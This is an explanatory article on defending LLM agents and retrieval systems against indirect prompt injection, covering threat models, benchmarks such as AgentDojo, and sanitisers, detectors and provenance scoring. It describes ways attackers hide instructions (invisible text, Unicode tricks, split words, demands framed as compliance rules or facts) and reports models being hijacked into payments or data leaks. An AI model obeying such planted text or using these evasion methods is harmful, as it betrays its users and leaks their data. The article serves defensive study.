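# Defending LLM applications against indirect prompt injection at retrieval, at the tool response and at the output

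## What is indirect prompt injection, and at which points can an application stop it?

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on applications that use a large language model (LLM). The attacker writes instructions into something the application will later read on a user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a support ticket. The model then follows those instructions alongside, or instead of, the user's. The result may be a slanted summary. Many of these applications can also take actions, so it may also be a payment to a stranger or a leak of private files. No known change to the model removes the problem, so developers add checks outside the model on documents as the application fetches them, on data as tools return it, and on the model's proposed actions before they take effect.

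### Why the model cannot tell instructions from data

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. It appends a token and repeats. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents the application has fetched must all go into that one sequence. The developer can label the parts, and training can make the model give some labels more weight than others. But the labels are also tokens, and a sentence in a fetched document affects the next token through the same computation as a sentence from the user.

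Indirect prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a careless program pastes them into its own query. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never runs the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned developers against relying on this comparison, arguing that a model has no separate channel for input.

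David C prefers an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. He advises using ordinary, deterministic code to limit what the system can do, and giving up an application if it cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

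This argument from how models work shows that the architecture offers no guarantee. How far training and labelling can lower the failure rate has to be measured. Engineers who run large products seem to share this outlook. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a technical problem one solves before moving on.

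### The user as victim

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and first referred to direct attacks, in which the user types something meant to make the model ignore the developer's rules. In an indirect attack, the user is innocent and usually unaware of the attack, and the attacker may never open the application.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that having a model process retrieved outside text is comparable to running a stranger's code. They demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. In one case, Bing's browser sidebar read the page the user had open, and text invisible to human visitors changed the model's behaviour.

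They also described how an attacker can deliver the injected text. The attacker can publish it and wait for a search to retrieve it, send it directly (for example, by emailing someone whose assistant reads the inbox), or persuade the user to paste it. They classified the possible outcomes using categories from conventional security: data theft, fraud, intrusion, the spread of malware, manipulated content and denial of service. Their qualitative demonstrations showed that such attacks could work on real products in early 2023, but did not measure how often they succeeded.

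### One turn of an agent

An agent is an application in which a language model chooses and calls tools over several steps to finish a user's task. In the invented example used throughout, a shop employee asks the shop's support assistant to summarise a ticket and email the customer the refund policy.

1. Request. The application places the employee's request in the model's sequence, after the developer's instructions and a description of the available tools.
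2. Retrieval. The application searches the shop's wiki and adds the refund policy to the sequence. Answering from passages fetched in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).
3. Tool call. The model writes a structured request to run a function, with a tool name and arguments: here the ticket tool and a ticket number. The surrounding software runs the function.
4. Tool response. The text of the ticket comes back and joins the sequence.
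5. Next decision. The model reads everything so far and proposes another tool call, this time to the mail tool, with a recipient, a subject and a body.
6. Output. The software sends the mail, and the model writes its summary for the employee.

A longer task repeats steps 3 to 5 many times. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to record what agents do, describes how agents may also store notes in a memory or exchange messages with other agents. Outside text can enter through the memory and the messages too.

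The retrieval checkpoint is in step 2, before the wiki page reaches the model. Software there can sanitise the page by deleting or rewriting parts of it, or drop the page if its source has a low provenance score, which is a number for how far the application trusts the source. The tool-response checkpoint is in step 4. Software there can run schema validation on the ticket, which checks that it has the declared fields, types and permitted values. It can also add an untrusted-field tag, which marks the text for the model as data, not instructions.

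The output checkpoint comes between steps 5 and 6, after the model has proposed a call but before the call runs. A tool-call gate can allow the call, block it or pass it to a person. It matters most for consequential arguments, the ones that decide who or what the call affects, such as the recipient's address. Controls at retrieval and at the tool response try to keep hostile text from steering the model. If they fail, the gate can still block the resulting call.

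In real systems, these checkpoints can overlap. For instance, if the developer offers the wiki search as a tool, the wiki page arrives as a tool response, so the retrieval and tool-response checkpoints become one.

Many applications reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets servers offer data, prompt templates and functions to an LLM application. Its specification requires applications to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but the protocol cannot enforce this, so application developers must implement the checks themselves.

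### What the attacker can do

The attacker can write to something the agent reads but cannot change the application's code, the developer's instructions or the employee's request. In the shop, anyone who can open a ticket could be an attacker. Planting text in the wiki is harder because it requires either editing rights or a page that copies material from outside.

Suppose the attacker has one of two goals:

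- (a) The assistant sends the shop's customer list to an outside address. The list sits in the ticket system, where the ticket tool can read it.
- (b) The assistant's reply to the customer states a false refund period.

Greshake and colleagues would file the first under information gathering and the second under manipulated content. They leave very different traces. Goal (a) requires the agent to read data that the task did not call for and to write to a stranger. Goal (b) requires only a wrong number in an email that the employee asked for, to the customer the employee had in mind. (How each goal fares under each control is a matter for the later comparison.)

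A wiki page that states the wrong period, but contains no instruction, leads to the same false reply as an attack with goal (b). Strictly, this is misinformation rather than injection, and a control that looks only for instructions will not detect it.

Attackers also differ in what they know. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and tailors the attack to it, so a defence that stops earlier attacks may do little against an adaptive one.

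### Attacks in the wild

For some years nearly all the evidence came from laboratories. In 2026 several groups went looking on the open web.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases that suggest an injection. They added results from two services that scan internet-facing servers and validated the matches, partly by hand. About half the matches were harmless, typically tutorials on prompt injection. That left 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. The crawl alone gave 9,676 pages, roughly one in 120,000 of the addresses searched. This is a minimum, because a phrase search misses unfamiliar wordings and other languages.

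Nearly 8,900 of the injections found in the crawl try to make a model produce garbage or otherwise break down, and thousands more come from site owners who want to keep AI scrapers off their content or detect bots. About 1,500 try to manipulate reputations, for example by forcing a positive review, which is similar to goal (b). Only 13 try to steal data, as in goal (a), but their main target was customer-support agents. The crawl also largely misses pages behind a login, where support agents often work. One cannot infer from these counts how many hostile tickets a shop receives.

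The researchers also tested 100 of the injections by giving the pages to 13 models in four formats and asking for a summary each time, for 5,200 runs in all. When the page was in plain text, models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs overall, and small models did so in 8%. Rates were lower when the input included the page's markup, partly because the longer input made some models fail outright. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it. The models could only write summaries, so these results are weak evidence of how agents with an email tool would behave.

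*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes a set of websites that posed as software documentation and carried hidden instructions meant to make a coding agent buy a bogus three-dollar licence. Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool, but no spending limit or real money, and ran it on 26 models. The agent made the payment with four of the models, two from Meta's Llama family and two from Google's Gemini. A second site impersonated a cryptocurrency service, and two models rated it legitimate under some conditions. No model did when it also had the genuine site for comparison.

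Zscaler sells protection against such sites, and its report does not identify any agent that paid the criminals. The wallet had received money, but in larger amounts, perhaps from earlier scams.

Google ran its own scan of the public web and reported in April 2026 that most injections were pranks, experiments or attempts to win better placement in AI answers, and that the malicious ones showed little sophistication. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give the starting number, so the rise is hard to interpret. Together, all three sources suggest that attackers have started using indirect prompt injection, that most are not yet very good at it, and that some current models will follow the injected instructions anyway.

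### Measuring attacks and defences

Tests of defences often use three measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacked trials in which the attacker achieves their goal. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when no attack is present, and utility under attack is the share it completes during an attack. Judging a defence requires all three, because an assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero but completes no user tasks.

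Much of the evidence on defences comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that simulates four working environments, each with data that the agent's tools can read and change. A user task is a request such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment, and places the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, in an email or on a web page.

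| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Attacked cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Some tasks require up to 18 consecutive tool calls. Ordinary code determines the outcome by comparing the environment before and after the run to see, for example, whether money was transferred or an email was sent. Other benchmarks use a second language model as the judge, which is risky because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. Debenedetti and colleagues count a run towards utility under attack only if the agent finishes the user's task and causes none of the attacker's side effects.

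The benchmark has grown, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that it contains over 900 pairs of tasks. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) uses it to compare 13 models from six providers.

AgentDojo's average attack success rate hides wide variation. In the original tests, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o with no added defence succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack environment, where outsiders control much of what the tools return, but never on one travel task that required two separate malicious actions. More capable models were also easier to attack at the time, probably because weaker ones failed at the attacker's task just as they failed at the user's. A low attack success rate can therefore result from a model's incompetence, so it should be read alongside benign utility.

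The stock attacks are also generic. To approximate an adaptive attacker, Debenedetti and colleagues tried four wordings on each case and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked, which raised the success rate by another 10%. This is still a much weaker test than an attacker who studies one particular defence and writes against it. They say it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack but is not robust.

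The benchmark also fits goal (a) better than goal (b). The sample injection tasks that Debenedetti and colleagues print all involve unwanted actions, as goal (a) does: sending a message, making a booking or making a transfer. In goal (b), the agent takes exactly the action requested and only the content is wrong. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a hotel listing makes the agent recommend that hotel every time, and they say that even strict isolation of the tools would not prevent it.

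## What does cleaning untrusted text remove, and what does it miss?

The same sanitisation software can clean a wiki page at the retrieval checkpoint or a ticket at the tool-response checkpoint. An application can clean stored documents once, when it adds them to the store, but each tool response is new, so the user has to wait while the application cleans it.

### Hidden text and odd characters

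The simplest cleaners delete text that a person would not see. Khodayari and colleagues loaded web pages containing injections in a browser and checked whether the injected text was visible. Some of it was tiny or transparent, had too little contrast with the background, or was placed outside the visible page. *PhantomLint* (2025) covers similar tricks in PDFs and web pages, and argues that a detector should not depend on any one hiding method. For example, a cleaner that looks for white text misses black text on a black background. A more general approach is to render the page as a browser would and pass on only what appears on the screen.

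Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes several characters designed to be invisible, and the software that splits text into tokens keeps them. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) uses these characters to test whether models act on instructions that people cannot see. A cleaner can delete them and replace look-alike letters with ordinary ones, a step engineers call normalisation.

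*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of injections in social web content, reports that models follow injected instructions less often when hidden markup is stripped and characters are normalised. Removing hidden text can worsen search results, because some of it is useful. The benchmark places some of its attacks in image descriptions, which blind readers rely on.

Source code needs more care because a comment, a string or even a variable name can mislead a model, and a careless deletion can break the program. *CodeSentinel* (2026) therefore cleans only the copy that the model reads and leaves the repository unchanged. In its stricter mode, it can delete comments, replace strings with neutral ones and rename variables consistently, and it then checks that the syntax is still valid. Across six families of attack, its average F1 score for identifying the hostile parts was 0.80, compared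 with 0.70 for the best rival. A score of 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

Rules can also target wording. *SPILLWAY* (2026) rewrites tool responses without calling a model. It removes text that imitates a new user turn, and replaces sentences with a placeholder if they address the agent about its task or claim that a payee's account has changed. Such rules are fast and predictable, but they catch only the wording their writers anticipated. One of them matches a benchmark's own attack template, which real attackers have no reason to use. The rule about accounts would presumably also remove a supplier's genuine notice that it has changed banks.

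In the shop, tickets arrive as plain text. An attacker who wants the customer list doesn't need to hide the request, because the assistant may read the ticket before any employee does.

### Blocking whole documents

A blocking classifier is a model trained on examples of clean and injected text. It scores each document, and the application discards the document or stops the agent if the score passes a threshold. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tested several detectors on 5,000 clean and 5,000 injected texts. *PISanitizer* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used documents of roughly 4,000 to 20,000 tokens, with the injection making up only a small part of each.

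| Detector | Tested by | Clean texts flagged | Injected texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Guard | Zhong and colleagues | 69.9% | 1.2% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | Zhong and colleagues | 2.5% | 46.5% |
| Attention Tracker | Zhong and colleagues | 14.0% | 19.5% |
| TaskTracker | Zhong and colleagues | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| Prompt-Guard | Geng and colleagues | 0% | 50–99% |
| Attention Tracker | Geng and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
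| DataSentinel | Geng and colleagues | 100% | 0% |

Prompt-Guard flagged most clean texts in one test and none in the other. The two research groups may have used different versions, and both were promoting their own defences. Still, the table suggests a threshold that suits one kind of text can fail badly on another.

Length alone can cause false alarms. Some detectors scan a document in small windows and flag it if any window looks suspicious. With a false-alarm rate of p per window and N windows, the rate for the whole document is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that a 1% rate per window becomes 98% for a 2,000-word document with 402 windows. The formula assumes that false alarms are independent across windows. Overlapping windows share text, so the real rate would be lower, but it would still rise with document length.

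The same compounding affects agents, because they read many tool responses in one task. If a detector flags 1% of clean responses, it will interrupt 18% of tasks with 20 responses. In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) put a blocking detector in front of GPT-4o on AgentDojo. No attack succeeded, but benign utility fell from 69% to 7%.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an application reads 10,000 documents, of which 10 are hostile. Its detector catches 90% of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It flags 9 hostile documents and about 100 clean ones, so only about 8% of the flagged documents are hostile.

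If a share h of documents is hostile, and the detector flags a share d of those and a share f of the clean ones, the share of alarms that are true is hd / (hd + (1 − h)f). When h is very small, the false-alarm rate f matters far more than the detection rate d. In the example, perfect detection would add only one true alarm. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09%, or one clean document in 1,110.

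*PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports the same calculation for real detectors. When one text in ten held an injection, 89% of the better detector's alarms were true, but only 7% were true when one in a thousand did, as in the example. Injections on the open web are rarer still. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about one page in 120,000, and at that rate the example's detector would raise about 1,300 false alarms for every true one.

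AUROC, a common score for detectors, does not reflect this because it does not depend on how common attacks are. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean case. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors that watch an agent's behaviour instead of its documents. One had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, but with 2% of runs under attack it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) uses a more useful measure, how many attacks a detector catches when it flags 1% of clean outputs, though the earlier example shows that even 1% can be too many.

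The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. The user's task may fail if the software throws away the whole document, but the user may never notice if it deletes one sentence.

### Rewriting by another model

An application can also have a second language model paraphrase each document. This keeps the meaning and breaks attacks that rely on exact phrasing. But the second model also reads the attacker's text and may follow the instructions in it.

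*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) tested paraphrasing on AlpacaFarm, a set of short prompts. In 82.7% of cases, the paraphrasing model carried out the injected task itself, which left the main model with no instruction to follow and made paraphrasing seem effective at first. This may be tolerable if the paraphraser has no tools, because it cannot send or delete anything. But it can still give the main model whatever text the attacker asked for, which is all goal (b) requires.

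Other systems ask the second model only to find and delete the injection. PromptArmor prompts a general-purpose model to do this, while DataFilter uses a model trained for the job. According to *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), PromptArmor sometimes deletes harmless content and DataFilter is more precise.

DataFilter was designed for fairly short inputs. Geng and colleagues tested PromptArmor and DataFilter on questions about whole research papers. The attack success rate was 92% with no defence, 74% with PromptArmor and 28% with DataFilter. DataFilter also lowered the quality score for answers about papers without injections from 0.32 to 0.20.

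*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) has a model parse each tool response and strip out whatever might trigger an unwanted action. Under severe attack, this defence matched or beat the rival defences on utility.

### Deleting instructions token by token

CommandSans, by Das and colleagues, applies an old rule of computer security, that data should not contain executable instructions. It labels each token in a tool response according to whether it belongs to an instruction addressed to an AI system, and deletes the tokens that do. It does not try to judge whether the instruction is malicious. For example, it keeps an email's request that its human reader post an application form, but deletes a sentence in the same email telling the reader's assistant to forward bank statements.

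To make training data, they had GPT-4 mark instructions to AI systems in 4,000 samples from two public datasets, none of them attacks. They then trained a small model of 279 million parameters, which is too limited to follow instructions itself and so is harder to hijack than a paraphraser. An extended version also learned from 5,431 synthetic tool responses containing injections. Its results on AgentDojo were:

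| Agent's model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, cleaned | Benign utility, undefended | Benign utility, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.67% | 3.48% | 69.07% | 77.32% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 4.95% | 0.74% | 88.66% | 84.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.02% | 0.84% | 79.38% | 74.23% |

The version trained without attacks lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 5.80%. Utility rose in some cases and fell in others, but much of that change may be chance, because each of the 97 user tasks counts for about one percentage point.

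Das and colleagues also trained a comparable model to delete only malicious injections. With it, the attack success rate against GPT-4o was 21.92%. The two models had different training data, which weakens the comparison, but the result suggests that it is easier for a model to learn to recognize any instruction to an AI than to recognize only attacks.

On BIPIA, a benchmark with subtler attacks, the ranking of the two versions reversed. The plain version cut the attack success rate from 57.1% to 13.8%, while the extended version cut it only to 26.5%. Neither helped much with questions about code, where the cleaner deleted the malicious instruction but left the malicious code beside it.

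Expert attackers then tried to beat the plain version of CommandSans. They had the agent's source code and could see which parts of their emails had been removed, but they did not have the trained model. Their success rate was 34.37% with no defence and 2.82% with CommandSans. Most of the successful attacks broke up words so that the classifier no longer recognised them. The extended version was trained partly to resist this, but nobody then wrote new attacks against it. One of the 360 submissions succeeded differently, by presenting its demand as a third party's compliance rule. Das and colleagues accept that detecting instructions does not solve this problem.

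Geng and colleagues find the injection by trying to make a model obey it. Their cleaner, PISanitizer, gives the untrusted text to a small open model with a request to do whatever the text says. The model generates a single token. The software then reads the model's attention weights, which are numbers that determine how strongly each earlier token influences the new one. A model has many layers, each with several "heads" that compute these weights separately. For each token k in the text, PISanitizer averages the weights over the H heads in each layer and keeps the highest average:

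s(k) = max over layers of [ (1/H) × sum over heads of a(k) ]

It smooths these scores along the text and groups nearby peaks. It deletes the tokens in the strongest group if that group passes a threshold, and repeats the process up to five times.

An injection strong enough to control the agent should also stand out in the attention weights, which makes it hard to hide. On long documents, cleaning reduced the attack success rate to 4% or less and removed fewer than one token on average from those without injections. It took about 1.8 seconds. Geng and colleagues also wrote six adaptive attacks, including some that searched automatically for wording with low attention weights, and none succeeded more than 4% of the time.

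AgentDojo was harder. With GPT-4o as the agent, PISanitizer lowered the attack success rate from 0.48 to 0.03 and raised utility under attack from 0.40 to 0.67, but benign utility fell from 0.82 to 0.71. Geng and colleagues examined the 13 cases in which cleaning affected utility. In 11 of them, it had deleted benign instructions that the task needed, such as a request to pay a bill into a particular account. (GPT-4o's undefended rate here is well above the one Das and colleagues measured, so the two cleaners' results are not directly comparable.)

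Zhong and colleagues also use attention weights, but they take them from the application's own model and train a detector on them. Their system, Rennervate, cut the attack success rate on Llama 3 from 60.8% to 0.2% for attacks like those in its training data. Developers using a closed model cannot see its attention weights, so they cannot use this method. PISanitizer avoids this problem by using a separate open model to clean the text.

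### Keeping or dropping whole sentences

SONAR, the system that Datta and colleagues built, compares each sentence with the user's request. It uses a natural-language-inference model, which takes a pair of sentences and estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For a trusted instruction I and a sentence S from the document, SONAR computes:

- alignment: P(I implies S) − P(I contradicts S)
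- override pressure: P(S contradicts I)

An ordinary fact scores near zero on both alignment and override pressure. A sentence that tells the model to abandon the user's task has low alignment and high override pressure. SONAR combines the two scores and marks any sentence whose combined score is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the document's average, as well as any sentence that reads like a command. Then it deletes the marked sentences, along with neighbours that conflict with the instruction or are closely tied to the marked text. Without this last step, the success rate of one type of attack rose from 1.44% to 25.48%.

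With the full method in place, no standard attack on Llama 3 succeeded more than 2% of the time on AlpacaFarm. An attacker who optimised the wording against the inference model did no better, and one who repeated the instruction three times succeeded 2.40% of the time.

To guard against very subtle attacks, SONAR deletes at least one sentence even when it finds nothing suspicious. This lowered performance on clean inputs by 4.3 percentage points on average. Those inputs were about two sentences long, so the effect on longer documents may well be smaller. A greater worry is that none of the three test datasets involved an agent with tools, and such agents often have to read sentences that look like commands.

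Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, do not look for attacks at all. They keep the passages most relevant to the user's question and drop the rest. An encoder turns the question and each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers in which texts with similar meanings lie close together. MINE looks for the set of passages C that maximises

MI(question, C) − 0.4 × Var(C)

Here MI is −½ log(1 − cos²θ), where θ is the angle between the question's embedding and the average embedding of the set. Var is the average squared distance of the passages from that average. The formula therefore favours passages that are close to the question and to one another. Since trying every set would take too long, MINE starts with equal weights on all passages, adjusts them in 20 small steps and keeps the top 5 passages from a short text or the top 40 from a long one.

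On short texts, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, MINE cut the average attack success rate from 70.5% to 0.55%. Accuracy without an attack barely changed, falling from 92.5% to 92.2%. Phan and colleagues then simulated an adaptive attacker who knew the algorithm and all its settings and wrote injections on the question's topic. The attack success rate rose to 4.76% on short texts and 23.20% on documents averaging about 4,000 words. The rate on long documents was still much lower than the 98.85% without a defence, but accuracy was 65%. A detector trained on labelled attacks stopped them all, but the model could then answer only 23% of the questions.

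MINE splits text at the ends of sentences, so it works less well on code and tables. It also needs a fairly specific question, and "Summarise this ticket" gives it little to match. It can also keep false text that is highly relevant to the question, such as a wrong refund period when the user asks about refunds.

### PARSE on real business documents

Most of these tests used short or artificial texts, but *PARSE* (Pai, 2026) used real company filings, US federal regulations, medical and scientific abstracts, and reports on software failures. These documents are full of language that resembles instructions, such as "shall" in regulations. They also contain details that a loose paraphrase loses. In one example, a paraphrase replaced exact sales figures with "substantial revenue growth".

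PARSE tries to neutralise instructions and keep the facts:

1. Domain label. A language model classifies the document as financial, legal, medical, scientific or DevOps, meaning the running of software systems.
2. Directiveness gate. In parallel, the model scores from 0 to 1 how much of the document recommends, instructs or claims authority. Below 0.5, the document gets a simple paraphrase and skips the remaining steps.
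3. Sentence scoring. The model rates how likely each sentence is to be an injection, given the domain, and lists the document's facts. A list of normal professional phrases caps the scores of sentences that contain them.
4. Fact-preserving rewrite. A stronger model heavily rewrites sentences that score 0.6 or more, lightly rewrites those between 0.3 and 0.6, and leaves the rest alone. Every listed fact must appear in the result.
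5. Consistency check. The model looks for missing facts. If it finds any, PARSE repeats the rewrite once and names them.

PARSE then returns the cleaned document with a record of the scores. The process takes three to five model calls and costs about one cent per document.

Pai built 122 tasks, each with a document of at most 500 words and an injection written in the style of its profession. The table gives the overall attack success rate, its p-value and utility, then the attack success rate in each domain. "Spotlighting" marks the document as data, and "sandwiching" repeats the task after the document. Llama Guard 4 is Meta's classifier for harmful content.

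| Defence | All | p-value | Utility | Legal | Financial | Medical | DevOps | Scientific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | – | 91.8% | 24.0% | 33.3% | 21.7% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Spotlighting | 18.9% | 0.038 | 92.6% | 20.0% | 20.8% | 17.4% | 8.0% | 28.0% |
| Sandwiching | 18.9% | 0.048 | 91.0% | 20.0% | 20.8% | 8.7% | 28.0% | 16.0% |
| Paraphrasing | 24.6% | 0.500 | 82.8% | 28.0% | 8.3% | 30.4% | 36.0% | 20.0% |
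| Llama Guard 4 | 18.9% | 0.004 | 64.8% | 16.0% | 25.0% | 8.7% | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| PARSE | 15.6% | 0.014 | 86.9% | 16.0% | 12.5% | 17.4% | 12.0% | 20.0% |
| PARSE, single analysis call | 32.8% | 0.974 | not measured | 40.0% | 37.5% | 34.8% | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| PARSE, gate by domain only | 22.1% | 0.292 | not measured | 20.0% | 33.3% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 24.0% |

Paraphrasing barely improved security and made the agent less useful. It had cut attack success by 55–84% in Pai's earlier tests on synthetic documents, so results on synthetic text can be badly misleading.

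PARSE had the lowest attack success rate, but the evidence for it is weak. Its p-value of 0.014 is the probability of seeing at least this large an improvement if PARSE made no difference. Pai compared seven defences with the baseline, and testing more defences makes it more likely that one will look good by chance. The usual correction divides the 5% threshold by seven, giving 0.0071, and PARSE's p-value is above that. Llama Guard 4's is below it, but Llama Guard 4 reduced utility by 27 percentage points.

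In whole tasks, 31 attacks succeeded with no defence, 23 with spotlighting and 19 with PARSE. Spotlighting needs no extra model calls, and the agent completed seven more legitimate tasks with it than with PARSE. A difference of four attacks is a weak reason to prefer PARSE, the more complicated system. Each domain column covers 23 to 25 tasks, too few to rank the defences.

A language model wrote the tasks, the attackers' goals and the injections, and no person checked them. The agent and the judges of its answers were also the same model. Pai acknowledges these limits and also reports that the gate sent 59% of the documents to simple paraphrasing, which showed no benefit in the same study. Pai did not keep the records needed to tell how those documents fared.

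PARSE has not been tested against an adaptive attacker. An attacker who knew the design could write mildly enough to stay below the gate's threshold, or could state a demand as a fact, which PARSE is designed to preserve. The false refund period in goal (b) already has that form.

### Ordinary prose and legitimate instructions

Cleaning can miss hostile text that reads like the text around it. In Pai's records of 84 documents, injected sentences scored 0.406 on average and legitimate ones 0.019, so knowing the domain helps. But only 42.2% of the injected sentences reached the 0.6 needed for a heavy rewrite. The language-model "Sanitizer" in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also doesn't remove tool output that looks benign.

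Attackers may not need an instruction. Geng and colleagues give the example of a planted sentence that recommends a malicious software package as the best of its kind. PISanitizer cannot catch it, because there is no instruction for the model to follow. As with the wiki page that states the wrong refund period, the application needs other evidence that the claim is false or its source unreliable.

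Cleaning can also remove instructions that the user wants the agent to follow. When an employee asks an assistant to pay an attached invoice or deal with a ticket, the details of the job are in the document. Suppose a customer writes to a shop, "Please send my receipt to my accountant," and gives an address. PISanitizer would probably delete the request. CommandSans would probably keep it because it addresses a person, but it might also keep an attacker's request for the customer list if that were worded just as politely and addressed to a member of staff.

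The two requests differ in what the sender is entitled to, which can't be determined from a ticket's wording. Geng and colleagues suggest using the cleaner to locate instructions, then having a person or a security policy determine whether the agent may carry them out. *SPILLWAY* combines its rewriting rules with a separate check on the target of each action, so it can still block an unknown recipient if hostile text gets through.

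## Can scoring the source of a document keep hostile text out?

Cleaners such as PARSE assess a document by its wording. An application can also score a document by its source, giving the shop's own policy page a higher score than an unchecked web page. This score is based on provenance, the record of where a text came from and what influenced it, and the application can use it to rank passages or drop them. Most published tests of this idea use planted passages that state a false fact and contain no instruction, so they are only partial evidence about prompt injection.

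### What a provenance record holds

According to *Data Provenance*, a page in RAND's AI security guide, tracking a document's source usually begins at ingestion, when the application collects the document from a database, a website or another system. The record can include the document's metadata and author, a hash and a digital signature. A hash is a short value computed from the text, and it changes if the text changes. A signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved that exact text.

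Here are two invented records for pages in the shop's wiki:

| Field | Refund policy | Supplier's warranty terms |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Written in the wiki | Copied from the supplier's website |
| Author | Head of support | Unknown |
| Time of ingestion | 3 March, 09:10 | 3 March, 09:10 |
| Signature | Head of support | None |
| Who can edit the original | Two managers | Unknown staff at the supplier |

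If the application recorded only "wiki" as the origin, it would trust both pages equally. A hash would not help against a hostile edit made before ingestion. It would also help little against later edits if the application fetches each page again when it changes, because the application would hash the hostile version too. A signature is harder to get around, but it shows only who approved the text, not whether it is true.

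The last row often matters most, because a source is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy person who can write to it. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out that FAISS, a popular library for searching documents, does not record who owns a document or who may change it. The surrounding software has to record this.

RAND suggests turning a record into a score using signals such as citation counts, the author's institution and how well the document fits the topic. These suggestions come mostly from vendors' advice, and RAND gives no test results for them.

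### From a record to a score

TriShieldRAG gives each retrieved passage a trust score:

trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Provenance comes from a list that gives a curated source 1.0, an unknown one 0.5 and a suspect one 0.1. Consistency is roughly the share of the passage's words that also occur in the other retrieved passages. Relevance is the search system's score for how well the passage matches the question, and it has the smallest weight because attackers write their passages to match the question. TriShieldRAG drops passages that score below 0.35 and sorts the rest by trust.

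| Page | Provenance | Consistency | Relevance | Trust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.475 | Kept |
| Suspect | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.295 | Dropped |
| Suspect | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.365 | Kept |
| Curated | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | Kept |

The threshold is lenient. An unknown page starts with 0.225, so a relevance of 0.625 is enough to keep it even if it shares nothing with the other passages. Suspect pages can also get through fairly easily. In one of the collections that Mohanty and colleagues used, clean passages had an average consistency of 0.563, and a suspect page with the same consistency would need a relevance of only 0.54.

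A curated page always passes, so genuine pages aren't dropped by mistake. A hostile edit to a curated page also passes, because the score is assigned to the source and does not fall when the text changes. If someone with editing rights changes the refund period from 30 days to 90, as in goal (b), the page keeps its score of 1.0.

Such a small change would barely affect the other two terms. Mohanty and colleagues cite a separate system, RAGShield, whose developers found that changing one number in a document left its embedding almost identical (cosine similarity above 0.999). RAGShield instead extracts the numbers and compares them with a registry built from several sources.

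### TriShieldRAG against an attacker who adapts

The standard attack in this literature is PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2025. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then plants five passages in the document store. Each passage has one part that helps the search system find it and another that asserts the wrong answer. According to Mohanty and colleagues, the attack succeeds against an undefended system in about 90% of cases.

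TriShieldRAG has three layers. First, an ingest filter looks for suspicious text in each document. The second layer is the trust score. In the third, three language models from different companies answer the question from the remaining passages and vote. The tests used the original PoisonedRAG passages and 100 questions from each of two public datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and retrieved five passages per question.

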